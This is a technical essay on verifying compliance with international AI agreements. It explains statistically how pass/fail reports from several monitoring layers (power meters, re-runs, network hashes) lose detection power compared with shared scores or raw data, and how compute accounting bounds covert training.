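Requiring four or five layers to fail makes false alarms rarer still, but none of the rules gives a false-alarm rate near the agreed 1%. The verifier has to accept more than twice that rate or give up almost half of the detections. If the layers reported scores instead, the verifier could set the threshold for their sum at any value.

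*Low-complexity Distributed Detection with One-bit Memory Under Neyman-Pearson Criterion* (Zeng, Ren and Wu, 2021) describes the general limit, which is that the combined likelihood ratio of $n$ one-bit reports has at most $2^n$ values, or 32 for five layers. If the five layers are identical, only the number of fails matters, so the ratio has only six values.

The textbook remedy is for the verifier to randomise. It always accuses after three or more fails, and accuses with probability 0.41 after exactly two. This gives a combined false-alarm rate of exactly 1% and a detection rate of 53%.

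A government is unlikely to accept that a random draw decided whether it was accused. Randomised rules are also unreliable when violations are rare. *Deterministic Bayesian information fusion and the analysis of its performance* (Thakur, 2014) studies sensors for detecting explosives, where real targets can be several orders of magnitude rarer than harmless objects. In that setting, the results of randomised rules vary so much from case to case that they rarely achieve their theoretical performance on realistic sample sizes, so Thakur looks for rules that always give the same verdict on the same readings. Violations of an AI treaty would also be rare. If only one occurs in ten years, the 53% average does little to help a verifier whose draw came out the wrong way.

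When the layers differ, the verifier has more combined false-alarm rates to choose from. Thomopoulos and colleagues analyzed five sensors with 5% false-alarm rates and detection rates between 91% and 95%. They found 21 rules that outperformed every individual sensor, with combined false-alarm rates from 0.003% to 2.3%, including one at 0.97%. Five identical sensors would have had only three such rules. Five sensors have ten possible pairs of failures and ten possible trios, and when the sensors differ, each combination has its own likelihood ratio. The verifier can then accuse on the more incriminating pairs but not on the others.

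A layer that goes offline causes a similar problem, and Abdelkader and colleagues note that the voting threshold has to change when reports are missing. Suppose that the network tap in the five-layer example breaks and the other layers keep their thresholds of 1.25. If the verifier still requires three fails, the false-alarm rate falls to 0.4%, but the detection rate drops from 68% to 47%, so a prover would benefit from a device that keeps breaking down. If the verifier requires two fails, it flags 5.8% of compliant sites. A verifier that has the four remaining scores can lower the threshold on their sum, which keeps the false-alarm rate at 1% and gives a detection rate of 75%.

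### Layers of unequal quality

Real layers would not be equally good at detecting violations. Suppose that a violation shifts one layer's average by 3 and the other four by 0.75 each. This again leaves the total evidence unchanged, since $3^2 + 4 \times 0.75^2 = 5 \times 1.5^2$. The ideal score of a layer with shift $\mu$ is $\mu x - \mu^2/2$, so when the verifier adds the scores, it gives each reading from the strong layer four times the weight of a reading from a weak one. With those weights it still detects 84.8% of violations.

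Adding the five readings without weights detects 63.9%, while the strong layer alone would detect 75.0%. A verifier who weights all layers equally can therefore do worse by including the weak ones.

Votes need weights too. For a layer that flags a fraction $p$ of compliant sites and $q$ of violating ones, Chair and Varshney's rule makes a fail count for more than a pass by

$$w = \ln\frac{q\,(1-p)}{p\,(1-q)}$$

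If all five thresholds are at 1.25, $w$ is 5.3 for the strong layer and 1.3 for each weak one, again about four to one. An unweighted 3-of-5 vote now detects only 35% of violations. The weighted vote, with a random draw to bring the false-alarm rate to exactly 1%, detects 40%. The improvement is small because the verifier receives the same "fail" whether the strong layer's reading is 1.3 or 3, and weighting the votes cannot recover the difference.

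One strong layer can also make the rest redundant. Zeng and colleagues give an example of three sensors with false-alarm rates of 16%, 32% and 39% and detection rates of 74%, 66% and 61%. The fraction inside the logarithm above is 14.9 for the best sensor and 4.1 and 2.4 for the others. Since $4.1 \times 2.4$ is only about 10, the two weaker sensors can't override the best one even when they agree with each other. At a false-alarm rate of 16%, the three sensors together detect 74% of events, the same as the best sensor alone. Scores from the weaker sensors could still help, because an unusually high reading from one of them might outweigh a borderline reading from the best.

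All of this requires the verifier to know how good each layer is. Nurellari, Aldalahmeh and colleagues (2015), in *Quantized Fusion Rules for Energy-Based Distributed Detection in Wireless Sensor Networks*, simulated ten sensors trying to detect an intruder's signal and compared six ways of combining their scores. The ideal weights did best, and equal weights did worst. But the ideal weights depend on how strongly the signal reaches each sensor, which nobody knows beforehand, so they also proposed weights based on each sensor's noise, which a network can measure in advance.

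AI inspectors would have the same difficulty. They can measure a power meter's false-alarm rate by running it at sites they trust, but its detection rate depends on how a state would cheat, and they will have few examples of cheating, if any. For whistleblower programmes and interviews, even a rough figure is hard to defend. Baker and colleagues say the effectiveness of both is unclear because it depends on how many accomplices there are, how loyal they are and how well they lie. Abdelkader and colleagues note that counting every layer's vote equally is the best rule only when the layers have equal error rates. Negotiators may choose it anyway, since neither side would have to accept the other's estimate of how well its own citizens keep secrets.

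## Can more layers or better thresholds make up the loss?

A verifier who gets only pass/fail reports can try to recover the lost detections by installing more layers or choosing better thresholds. In the five-layer example, adding the scores detected 84.8% of violations at a 1% false-alarm rate, while the best vote detected 68.0%. The table shows how voting performs as the verifier adds layers of the same quality, resetting the thresholds each time to keep the combined false-alarm rate at 1%.

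| One-bit layers | Best rule | Threshold for each layer | One layer's false-alarm rate | Combined detection rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 3 of 5 fail | 1.25 | 10.6% | 68.0% |
| 6 | 4 of 6 fail | 0.94 | 17.3% | 76.5% |
| 7 | 4 of 7 fail | 1.07 | 14.2% | 82.6% |
| 8 | 5 of 8 fail | 0.85 | 19.8% | 87.6% |

Seven voting layers perform slightly worse than five that share their scores, and eight perform slightly better. But the three extra layers must be as good as the first five and make independent errors. Baker and colleagues list only six kinds of layer, and a second power meter on the same building would share most of the first one's causes of error.

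If each layer instead keeps its stand-alone threshold of 2.33, the verifier needs fifteen layers and a rule that makes an accusation when at least two of them fail. This setup detects 84.3% of violations, so replacing one layer that reports its score takes three that report only pass or fail at the strict threshold.

### Why strict layers waste the most

The loss is easiest to calculate when a violation barely moves each reading. Suppose it raises every layer's average reading by a small amount $\mu$, and each layer reports fail when its reading is above $t$. As before, $\Phi(t)$ is the chance that a compliant site's reading falls below $t$, and $\varphi(t)$ is the height of the bell curve at $t$.

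If the verifier adds the readings of $n$ layers, a violation moves the total by $\mu\sqrt{n}$ standard deviations, as in the previous section's formula.

If the verifier counts fails, a violation raises each layer's chance of failing by about $\mu\varphi(t)$, and the expected count by $n\mu\varphi(t)$. The standard deviation of the count is $\sqrt{n\,\Phi(t)(1-\Phi(t))}$. Dividing one by the other gives the shift in standard deviations, which is again proportional to $\sqrt{n}$ but smaller. The squared ratio of the two shifts is the efficiency of a one-bit report:

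$$e(t) = \frac{\varphi(t)^2}{\Phi(t)\,(1-\Phi(t))}$$

An efficiency of one half means that the verifier needs twice as many layers to get the same detection rate.

| One layer's false-alarm rate | Threshold | Evidence kept | Voting layers needed to replace one that shares its score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0 | 64% | 1.6 |
| 25% | 0.67 | 54% | 1.9 |
| 10% | 1.28 | 34% | 2.9 |
| 5% | 1.64 | 22% | 4.5 |
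| 1% | 2.33 | 7% | 14 |
| 0.1% | 3.09 | 1% | 88 |

The best threshold is in the middle of the bell curve, where the efficiency is exactly $2/\pi$. There, a shift of 0.1 raises a layer's fail rate from 50% to 54%. With the threshold at 2.33, the same shift raises it from 1% to 1.3%, so almost every report is a pass whether or not the prover is cheating. Most of the evidence is a slight upward shift in ordinary readings, and a layer with the stricter threshold reports all of those readings as passes.

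The best threshold for a layer depends on whether it will be used alone or combined with others. A high threshold makes a single instrument's alarms more trustworthy, but when many weak instruments are combined, each should report fail on about half of all compliant days. A single fail from such a layer is almost no evidence of a violation, so governments would have to agree never to treat one as an accusation.

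Repeated reports can replace extra layers if the errors on different days are independent. Suppose a hidden training run raises a meter's daily reading by 0.3 standard deviations, and the verifier wants a 90% chance of detecting it with a 1% chance of a false alarm over the whole period. Adding up the daily readings takes about 145 days. A daily pass or fail takes about 230 days with the threshold at 0, and well over a thousand with the threshold at 2.33 standard deviations. If the hidden run lasts five months, only adding up the readings reaches the 90% target in time. More days would not correct for a badly calibrated meter, because its error would be in the same direction every day.

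### Strong signals

The formula assumes that the fail rate rises in proportion to the shift, which isn't true for strong violations. In the five-layer example, the shift is 1.5. A proportional rise would take a strict layer's fail rate from 1% to about 5%, but the true figure is 20%, because the shifted bell curve is much higher at the threshold than the original. A fail is then strong evidence, and a strict layer loses much less than the 93% in the table. This is why fifteen strict layers were enough in that example, although the formula gives about seventy.

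For a strong signal, the equivalent of the mid-point threshold is halfway between the compliant and violating averages. Efficiency at this threshold falls slightly as the signal grows. To see this, the verifier needs a measure of evidence that does not assume a weak signal.

### How fast errors shrink

Suppose that the verifier cares equally about false alarms and misses. As independent layers are added, the chance of a wrong verdict eventually shrinks roughly like $e^{-nC}$, where $C$ is a constant called the error exponent. Its best possible value is the Chernoff information, which Tarighati and Jaldén (2015), in *Rate Allocation for Decentralized Detection in Wireless Sensor Networks*, use to compare ways of dividing a fixed number of bits among sensors. For two bell curves whose averages differ by $\mu$, it is $\mu^2/8$ for each reading. For a one-bit report that is wrong with probability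 $\varepsilon$ in both directions, it is

$$C = -\ln\left(2\sqrt{\varepsilon(1-\varepsilon)}\right)$$

In the five-layer example, a threshold of 0.75 gives each layer a false-pass rate and a false-fail rate of 22.7%. Pass/fail results then have an error exponent of 0.178 per layer, which is 63% of the 0.281 for scores. Once there are many layers, each extra one cuts the error rate by about 25% if the verifier combines the layers' scores and by about 16% if it takes a vote of their pass/fail results.

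| Layers | Error rate, scores added | Error rate, majority of one-bit reports |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 4.7% | 8.0% |
| 15 | 0.18% | 0.94% |
| 25 | 0.009% | 0.13% |

Both error rates fall exponentially as independent layers are added, so a verifier who can keep adding them will reach any target with either the vote or the sum. But the vote's error rate is 1.7 times the sum's with five layers and about 15 times with 25.

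A treaty would more likely fix the false-alarm rate, so what matters is how quickly misses become rare as layers are added. *Distributed Detection in Ad Hoc Networks Through Quantized Consensus* (Zhu and Chen, 2016) gives the standard result for that case, Stein's lemma. The exponent for the miss rate is a Kullback–Leibler divergence, this time the average of $-\ln\Lambda$ at compliant sites, and it is typically smaller for one-bit reports than for full data. In the five-layer example it is 1.125 for scores and at most 0.72 for a pass or fail, and reaching 0.72 takes a threshold of about 0.3, which flags 38% of compliant sites. With the threshold at 2.33 the exponent is only 0.19, so in the long run one layer sharing its score would be worth six layers reporting pass or fail at that threshold, not three.

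The arrangement of the reports also matters. Zhu and Chen cite a proof that if sensors stand in a chain, each passing a single bit to the next, the overall chance of error cannot shrink exponentially. An inspection would have this weakness if it moved from office to office and each office forwarded only "still fine" or "suspicious". Their own scheme recovers the full exponent with one-bit messages, but only because the sensors keep exchanging them with their neighbours until they agree on the average score. If those messages crossed the confidentiality boundary, they would disclose far more in total than one bit per layer.

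Designers of a large system can at least avoid setting a separate threshold for every layer. In *Decentralized Detection with Many Sensors*, Sanjari, Saldi and colleagues (2025) prove that when sensors have equally good, independent readings, a single shared rule is nearly optimal for a large number of sensors and optimal in the limit of infinitely many.

### Many simple sensors or a few detailed ones

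Engineers of wireless networks have sometimes concluded that one-bit sensors are the best choice. In *Decentralized detection in sensor networks*, Chamberland and Veeravalli (2003) asked how to divide a limited number of bits among sensors that share a radio channel. A designer could use many sensors that send one bit each or fewer that send detailed reports.

If one bit can carry at least half of the Chernoff information in a raw reading, the best use of a fixed bit budget is to put all of it into one-bit sensors. A sensor that sends two or more bits can't supply more than all the information in its reading, which is at most half a reading's worth per bit, so one-bit sensors do at least as well.

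They proved that a suitable threshold exists for bell-curve readings with equal scatter and for exponentially distributed readings. For bell-curve readings, the mid-point threshold keeps 64% of the exponent for very weak signals, 63% at a shift of 1.5 and 60% at a shift of 4. The share falls towards one half as the signal grows but stays above it. Chamberland and Veeravalli (2007) later wrote in *Wireless Sensors in Distributed Detection Applications* that for most detection problems the first few bits hold most of the information in a reading.

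The theorem is about a setting where bits are scarce and sensors are plentiful. In AI verification, sensors are scarce because both sides must vet every device and there are few kinds of evidence. A limit on the total number of bits leaving a site would resemble Chamberland and Veeravalli's problem only if inspectors could add independent layers as easily as an engineer adds sensors.

Tarighati and Jaldén studied the case where the number of sensors is capped. They proved that splitting the bits evenly among the sensors is best if each additional bit from a sensor adds no more than the one before it. This condition held in their numerical tests on bell-curve readings. With six sensors and twelve bits, two bits from each gave a lower error rate than the uneven splits they tried. So when the number of sensors is capped, the spare bits go into more detailed reports from each sensor.

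### A badly placed threshold

Bell curves are a favorable case for one-bit reports, because a violation slightly changes the odds of every reading. In *Communication-constrained hypothesis testing*, Pensia, Jog and Loh (2023) bound the loss for any pair of distributions. They measure it in sample size, the number of independent readings a verifier needs for the false-alarm and miss rates to add up to at most 10%. If a verifier that sees the full readings needs $n^*$ of them, one that sees one-bit reports with a well-chosen threshold needs at most $n^* \log n^*$, up to a constant factor, and some problems require that many.

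The obvious threshold can do far worse. It has the layer report fail whenever the reading is more probable under violation than under compliance, a rule that statisticians call Scheffé's test. For some problems it needs about $(n^*)^2$ readings. Pensia and colleagues give an example with three possible outcomes, whose probabilities depend on a small number $\rho$. Here it is with $\rho = 0.01$, dressed up as an imaginary traffic check:

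| Result of the check | Compliant site | Violating site | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forbidden traffic | 0 | 1% | infinite |
| Light traffic | 50% | 48% | 0.96 |
| Heavy traffic | 50% | 51% | 1.02 |

Scheffé's test reports a fail for both forbidden traffic and heavy traffic, since both are more likely at a violating site. Compliant sites then fail 50% of the time and violating sites 52%, and telling these rates apart takes about 6,800 readings.

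A layer that reports fail only for forbidden traffic never flags a compliant site. A violating site goes undetected through $n$ readings with probability $0.99^n$, which drops below 10% after 230 readings. A verifier who saw every result in full would need practically the same number, so this one-bit report loses almost nothing.

With $\rho = 0.001$, the better threshold needs about 2,300 readings and Scheffé's test about 676,000. Making the decisive clue ten times rarer multiplies the first number by 10 and the second by 100.

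The paper explains the difference with the squared Hellinger distance, $\sum_i(\sqrt{p_i}-\sqrt{q_i})^2$, where $p_i$ and $q_i$ are the probabilities of outcome $i$ at violating and compliant sites. The number of readings needed is roughly proportional to one over this distance. The distance is 0.01025 for the full results in the table. Reporting only forbidden traffic keeps 0.01003, or 98% of it, while Scheffé's test keeps 0.0004, or 4%. Under that test, a layer sends the same "fail" for forbidden traffic as it does on every busy day.

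For the bell curves above, by contrast, the "violation is likelier" threshold is the halfway point, which is about the best choice for weak signals. No single rule of thumb suits both cases, because a loose threshold works when a violation shifts every reading slightly and a strict one works when it leaves a rare but decisive trace.

### Why the loss is only logarithmic

The proof of the upper bound sorts the outcomes by likelihood ratio. If outcomes at least twice as probable under violation as under compliance account for a good share of the total distance, a threshold at a ratio of two keeps at least 1/400 of that total, however rare those outcomes are.

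The harder case is when the evidence comes from ratios between one and two. Some outcomes might be 50% more probable under violation than under compliance, others 25% more, others 12% more, and so on. A single threshold can be well placed for only one of these levels. Outcomes with ratios very close to one contribute too little to matter, which leaves about $\log n^*$ levels. At least one of them must hold at least an average share of the evidence, so a threshold placed there keeps at least about $1/\log n^*$ of it. The loss is greatest when the evidence is spread evenly over these levels. The same argument applies in reverse to outcomes that point towards compliance.

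The bound describes how the loss grows as problems get harder, but it is little help in sizing a system of a dozen layers. The general version has a constant of 1,800, which was not optimized. Calculations like those for the five-layer example are much more informative for a system that small.

Choosing a threshold also requires knowing the two distributions, and a mistake about them can lead to false accusations. Suppose an unforeseen software fault makes compliant sites show "forbidden traffic" 1% of the time. A verifier who accuses after a single such result in 230 readings would accuse 90% of compliant sites. Pensia and colleagues show that Scheffé's test tolerates errors in the assumed probabilities up to some fraction of the gap between the two hypotheses, which is two percentage points here. For the more efficient threshold, their guarantee covers only errors of around the square of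 that gap, or 0.04%. Their framework can also design thresholds for larger errors, again with at most a logarithmic loss compared with a verifier who sees the full readings and faces the same errors.

A designer who doesn't know the distributions can try to learn a threshold from examples. Guo, He and colleagues (2026), in *Model-Driven Deep Learning for Distributed Detection with Low-Bit Quantization*, train a small neural network to set the probability of reporting a "1" for each reading. The training minimises an exact formula for the error rate of the combined verdict, so the network learns a reporting rule suited to the whole group of sensors instead of to one. In their simulations, the multi-bit version approached the performance of a detector with all the data as the number of bits rose. The method needs labelled readings from both hypotheses, and examples of real violations will be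 scarce.

The one-bit limit increases the number of readings needed by much more if the verifier wants to know which violation is taking place. With $M$ possible explanations of the readings, the number needed grows like $\log M$ if the verifier has full data. Pensia and colleagues prove that with short reports it can grow in proportion to $M$, even if each layer chooses what to report after seeing the earlier reports. Going from 8 explanations to 64 would double the number needed with full data and multiply the number needed with short reports by eight.

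### Rare violations and layers that adapt

The 2023 bound assumed that compliance and violation were equally likely beforehand, which poorly describes a treaty that most parties keep. In *The Sample Complexity of Simple Binary Hypothesis Testing*, Pensia, Jog and Loh (2024) extended the analysis to unequal chances and found that the direction of the evidence then matters a great deal.

Suppose one site in a thousand is cheating, and the verifier wants to misjudge at most one site in ten thousand. If cheating sites leave a mark in 1% of readings and honest sites never do, 230 readings are enough. If honest sites leave the mark in 1% of readings and cheating sites never do, the verifier has to infer cheating from the mark's absence, which takes 917 readings. As cheating becomes rarer, and the allowed error shrinks in proportion, the first number stays at 230 while the second grows. Evidence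 that only a violator could produce is therefore especially valuable when violations are rare.

For one-bit reports, the 2024 paper's upper bound on the loss grew with $\log(n^*/\alpha)$, where $\alpha$ is the probability of the less likely hypothesis. If $n^* = 100$ and cheating occurs in one case in a thousand, that logarithm is 2.5 times $\log n^*$. It was unclear whether a rarer hypothesis increased the loss or the proof was loose.

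*The Sample Complexity of Distributed Simple Binary Hypothesis Testing under Information Constraints* (Kazemi, Pensia and Jog, 2025) shows that the loss factor is at most of order $\log n^*$ however rare violations are, as long as the verifier wants an overall error rate no higher than one sixteenth of the chance of a violation. The paper also constructs problems at every level of rarity where the loss factor is that large. If each report can take $D$ values instead of two, the loss factor shrinks to about $\log(n^*)/D$, and disappears up to a constant once $D$ reaches $\log n^*$.

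Kazemi and colleagues also considered adaptive layers, where each layer sees the earlier reports and sets its own threshold accordingly, for example by becoming more sensitive after two fails. They proved that this can cut the number of readings by at most a factor of about four compared with giving every layer the same fixed threshold. A factor of four would matter to an inspector with twenty devices to install, but the proof doesn't show that any adaptive scheme achieves it. An adaptive scheme would also let a prover who saw the reports work out how sensitive the next layer would be.

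### When more layers make detection worse

All of these results assume that the verifier adjusts the voting rule to the layers. If the rule is fixed, adding layers can reduce the detection rate. Researchers who summarise scientific literature ran into this problem.

Vote counting is a simple way to summarise many studies of a treatment. It sorts them into significant benefit, significant harm and no significant effect, then takes the largest group as the answer. According to *Vote-Counting Procedures In Meta-Analysis*, many authors consider the method crude, flawed and worthless. Viechtbauer (2016) cites Hedges and Olkin's 1985 result that when each study has little chance of detecting a true effect, vote counting fails to find it even as the number of studies grows without limit.

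This happens because of the law of large numbers. If each study has a 20% chance of reaching significance, then among very many studies close to 20% will be significant. About 80% will land in the "no significant effect" pile, so adding studies makes it nearly certain that the wrong answer will win.

Strict verification layers under a majority rule behave the same way. If layers like those in the five-layer example each have a threshold of 2.33, each one flags 1% of compliant sites and 20% of violating ones.

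| Layers | Detection rate if a majority must fail | Detection rate with the best count that keeps false alarms at or below 1% | Detection rate, scores added |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| 5 | 6.1% | 27% (2 of 5) | 84.8% |
| 15 | 0.5% | 84% (2 of 15) | 99.98% |
| 25 | 0.05% | 91% (3 of 25) | over 99.99% |

Under the majority rule, adding layers makes an accusation less likely. One layer detects more violations than five, and five detect more than 25. The one-bit reports cause only part of this loss, since requiring fewer failures for an accusation recovers most of the detections from the same reports (third column).

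Pooling the studies' estimates avoids the problem. A fixed-effect meta-analysis assumes that every study measures the same underlying effect, and averages the results with more weight on the more precise studies. *Power analysis for random‐effects meta‐analysis* gives a short proof that, under this assumption, the pooled test is always more likely to detect a true effect than any single study. Adding weighted scores across layers is the counterpart of this pooling, and it relies on the similar assumption that the violation shows up in every layer.

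A majority vote is sometimes the best way to combine reports, as in an example from Chamberland and Veeravalli's 2007 article where the two hypotheses are equally likely and each sensor reports only whether its reading is above or below the halfway point. Each sensor is right more than half the time under both hypotheses, so extra votes help. But a layer strict enough to be trusted alone will usually miss more than half of all weak violations. If a treaty requires most layers to report a fail before anyone may accuse, its drafters need to loosen the thresholds, or lower the required count each time they install another strict layer.

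## When must layers share raw data and not only scores?

In every comparison so far, the best verifier has been one that adds up the layers' scores. A verifier with the layers' original measurements might do better, depending on how those measurements are related across layers.

### Why scores are enough for independent layers

Let two layers take readings $x_1$ and $x_2$, where a reading can be anything from a single number to a month of detailed logs. Assume that the readings are independent at compliant sites and also at violating ones. Their joint probability is then the product of the separate probabilities under each hypothesis, so the likelihood ratio of the pooled data splits into two factors, and its logarithm into a sum:

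$$\ln\frac{p(x_1,x_2 \mid \text{violation})}{p(x_1,x_2 \mid \text{compliance})} = \ln\Lambda_1(x_1) + \ln\Lambda_2(x_2)$$

The left side is the ideal score for all the raw data analysed together. The verifier can compute this score by adding two numbers, and by the Neyman–Pearson lemma, a threshold on it is the best test. The rest of the data would not change the verdict, even if each layer recorded terabytes.

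Xu, Zhu and Chen (2013), in *Decentralized Data Reduction with Quantization Constraints*, describe the same fact in terms of sufficient statistics, which are summaries that keep everything the data contain about a question. If the sensors are independent given the truth, summaries that are sufficient for each sensor's own data are together sufficient for all the data. In an example from Thakur, two sensors each take five normally distributed measurements of an unknown quantity. The expected squared error is 1/11 whether a centre combines all ten measurements or just one estimate from each sensor.

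"The truth" here has to include which violation is taking place. A hidden training run and a forbidden use of a permitted model might leave different traces. Two layers can be independent for each of these and still be dependent when a treaty lumps them together as "violation", because a high reading on one layer makes one kind of cheating more likely, which changes what to expect from the other layer. Having each layer send one score for each kind of violation fixes this. Thakur gives an example of the loss when sensors send less. An object belongs to one of four classes, numbered 0 to 3, and two sensors each take one reading of it. The expected squared error is 0.355 if the sensors send their readings and 0.579 if each sends only its best guess at the class.

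### Evidence that neither layer has alone

Now suppose two layers each record one bit. At a compliant site the bits always match, and are equally likely to be both 0 or both 1. At a violating site they always differ, and each layer is equally likely to have the 1.

Each layer's bit is 1 half of the time whether or not the prover is cheating, so either value gives a likelihood ratio of 0.5/0.5 = 1 and a score of 0. A verifier who adds the scores gets 0 every day and can only guess, but one who sees both bits is never wrong. Reporting the scores more precisely would not help, because 0 is already the exact value.

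In the design by Cankaya and colleagues, a re-run has to reproduce the hash that the network tap recorded. At any site, either hash alone looks like a random string, so all the evidence is in whether the two match. Because identical data always give identical hashes, the check works without showing anyone the raw data. The layers therefore need to share something that can be compared, which can be much shorter than the data but can't be a score.

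Comparing hashes doesn't work when honest records agree only approximately. Haim and Kochman (2018), in *On Binary Distributed Hypothesis Testing*, study two long strings of random bits that disagree at one rate under the first hypothesis and at a higher rate under the second. Each string alone looks like coin flips under both hypotheses, so the difference shows only when the strings are compared. If honest records disagree in 1% of positions and dishonest ones in 5%, hashes of the full strings would differ at practically every site, compliant or not. The layers could instead reveal the same 200 randomly chosen positions. Flagging every site with seven or more disagreements would catch 88% of violations and flag 0.4% of compliant sites.

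Haim and Kochman treat this partial reveal as a baseline and improve on it with error-correcting codes. They also cite a result that if the reports grow more slowly than the records, the chance of error can't fall exponentially as the records get longer. One bit per layer is the extreme case, since the report doesn't grow at all.

Nobody has a general formula for how much a short report can achieve in such comparisons. In *Distributed Hypothesis Testing Against Dependence*, Wu and Watanabe (2026) study the case where one party sends a limited message to another that has its own full record. Researchers had found exact answers only for special cases where the alternative hypothesis is that the two records are independent. Wu and Watanabe solve the reverse case, where the alternative is that the records are dependent, and disprove an earlier conjecture about it. A treaty designer who wants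 the shortest report that still allows a comparison would have to analyse the particular instruments.

### Two sensors that share their noise

Most pairs of real layers would be less extreme than the two-bit example. Engineers commonly model their readings as bell curves with correlated noise, as in *Distributed Detection over Random Networks* (2010).

In a hypothetical example, two neighbouring buildings each have a power meter. Weather and shared cooling affect both readings, so their noise has a correlation of 0.9. A violation occurs only in the first building and raises its average reading by one standard deviation.

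The second meter's readings have the same distribution with or without a violation, so its score is always 0 and the sum of the scores equals the first meter's score. At a 1% false-alarm rate, the verifier detects $\Phi(1 - 2.326) = 9\%$ of violations.

A verifier with both readings can use the second meter to predict the noise in the first. The best prediction is $0.9x_2$, and the difference $x_1 - 0.9x_2$ has a standard deviation of only $\sqrt{1-0.9^2} = 0.436$. The violation still raises this difference by 1, which is 2.29 standard deviations, so the detection rate is $\Phi(2.29 - 2.326) = 49\%$.

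| Meter 1 | Meter 2 | Evidence from the separate scores | Evidence from both readings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | −0.3 | 1.6 times as probable under violation | 57 times as probable under violation |
| 2.5 | 2.5 | 7.4 times as probable under violation | 3.7 times as probable under compliance |

A verifier using the scores would raise an alarm on the second day, which was probably just hot, and not on the first.

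If the sensors' noise has correlation $\rho$, the violation appears as a shift of $1/\sqrt{1-\rho^2}$ standard deviations to a verifier with both readings. The gain is small until the sensors share most of their noise. The verifier detects 12% of violations at a correlation of 0.5, 49% at 0.9 and practically 100% at 0.99.

Even one-bit reports can outperform the scores here if the designers choose the bits so that the verifier can compare the two meters. If the first meter reports whether its reading is above 0.98, the second reports whether its reading is below 0.5, and the verifier accuses when both are true, the verifier detects about 21% of violations with 1% false alarms. The bits do better because the second meter's bit contains information about the weather that its score lacks.

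Correlation doesn't always make raw data necessary. If the violation raised both meters' readings by one standard deviation, the sum of the scores would be the right quantity to test, although the second meter would add almost nothing (the detection rate would be 9.7%). But a verifier who wrongly believed that the meters were independent would set the threshold too low and flag 4.6% of compliant sites instead of 1%.

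To decide what each layer should send, Xu and colleagues suggest looking for a hidden quantity that explains the dependence between the readings. Once this quantity is known, the readings must be independent, and the violation must affect them only through it. Each layer then summarises its evidence about the quantity. For the meters, the quantity would be the shared weather effect together with the first building's load, and the second meter would send its estimate of the weather effect. Whoever combines the reports would judge whether anything looks suspicious.

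### Comparing declared work with measured power

In AI verification, the main check of this kind is compute accounting. Baker and colleagues use the term for checking whether a site's declared uses account for nearly all the computing it did. In the version described in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025), the operator adds up its declared and verified work, compares the total with what its chips could have done, and shows that too little capacity is left over for a violation.

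A data centre might normally draw between 50 and 90 megawatts. One day the meter reads 80, so the power layer reports a pass. Every declared job gives the right result when re-run, so the re-running layer also reports a pass. But the declared jobs should have needed only 60 megawatts. Neither score could reflect the unexplained 20 megawatts, because neither layer had both numbers. Finding the gap requires comparing the meter's record with the list of jobs, which the prover will want to keep secret unless the comparison can happen in a shared environment inside the confidentiality boundary.

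An honest site can also perform more operations than it declares. Chips often repeat operations during training because recomputing a result takes less memory than storing it. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* gives an example in which an operator declares a run of $10^{25}$ operations and the chips perform $1.5 \times 10^{25}$. Baker and colleagues suggest that the rules could cap the ratio of performed to declared operations, though a strict cap would make training less efficient.

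Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, work out how much a power record can establish. The total energy $E$ that a chip uses over some period is

$$E = r_d C_d + r_u C_u + E_0$$

Here $C_d$ is the number of declared operations, $C_u$ the number of undeclared ones, $r_d$ and $r_u$ the energy per operation of each kind, and $E_0$ the overhead, such as the energy an idle chip uses. The verifier knows $E$ and $C_d$, but knows $r_d$, $r_u$ and $E_0$ only to within a range.

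1. An honest site might have been at the top of every range, so the verifier can't treat a total below that level as suspicious.
2. The site might really have been at the bottom of every range. The difference is energy that the verifier can't assign to anything.
3. Dividing that energy by the least an operation could take gives a limit on undeclared work:

$$C_u \le \frac{(r_d^{\max} - r_d^{\min})\,C_d + \Delta E_0}{r_u^{\min}}$$

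4. Undeclared work also has to fit into the machine time that the declared work leaves free. The bound is the smaller of these two limits, taken for whatever amount of declared work is worst for the verifier.

Hidden work is measured here relative to the chip's capacity, which is the number of operations it could do in the period at full speed in the declared work's number format. On an Nvidia A100, the energy per declared operation ranged from 1.10 to 2.19 picojoules even when the verifier had confirmed the format. The power record can't rule out hidden work of up to 1.16 times the chip's capacity. (The figure can exceed 1 because chips process some number formats faster than others.) This is a worst case, and perhaps no real workload could be at the unfavourable end of every range at once. But the researchers also ran pairs of workloads that used the same total energy, and in one pair the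 amounts of computing differed by 0.41 of capacity. The true ambiguity is between 0.41 and 1.16.

Kimpson and colleagues assume a perfect meter, so none of this uncertainty is noise that would average out. A better meter or another year of readings would leave the bound where it is. It falls only when the verifier gets a different kind of information:

| What the verifier has, each row adding to the one above | Hidden work it can't exclude |
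|---|---|
| Power record and confirmed number format | 1.16 |
| Re-run of the declared work at an observed operating point | 0.34 |
| Assumption about what type of work the hidden work would be | 0.071 |
| Assumption that the overhead is that of a chip in use | 0.059 |

The operating point is the chip's clock speed and voltage. If the verifier doesn't know it, re-running the declared work leaves the bound at about 1, because the energy per operation depends on the clock speed. As with the two bits, the re-run helps little until the verifier also knows the clock speed. No method of observing the clock is ready yet, though Kimpson and colleagues think an antenna beside the rack might work.

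I would treat 0.059 as a target for engineers and not as something an inspector could rely on.

Its last two steps depend on assumptions about the prover. The measurements come from one model of chip and use the chip's own energy counter instead of an outside meter. The figure of 0.34 assumes that the verifier's hardware uses nearly the same energy per operation as the prover's. If the gap were four times as large, which might be realistic between different makers' chips, the figure would be about 0.54.

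### Checking the layers themselves

To use any of these methods, a verifier has to know how strongly the layers' errors are correlated. That correlation is easy to estimate from daily readings but hard to estimate from pass/fail results.

Suppose two layers have a correlation of 0.3 at compliant sites. With a hundred days of readings, a verifier could estimate this correlation to within about 0.1. If the layers report only pass or fail, the verifier has to count the days on which both fail. With each threshold at 2.33 standard deviations, joint failures happen about once in five years, compared with once in 27 years for independent layers, so the treaty might come up for renewal before anyone noticed the correlation. With looser thresholds of 1.25, they happen on about nine days a year instead of four, and the verifier would still need a year or more to be reasonably sure that the layers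 are correlated.

If every pair of layers in the five-layer example had a correlation of 0.3, the 3-of-5 vote would flag 3.9% of compliant sites instead of the agreed 1%.

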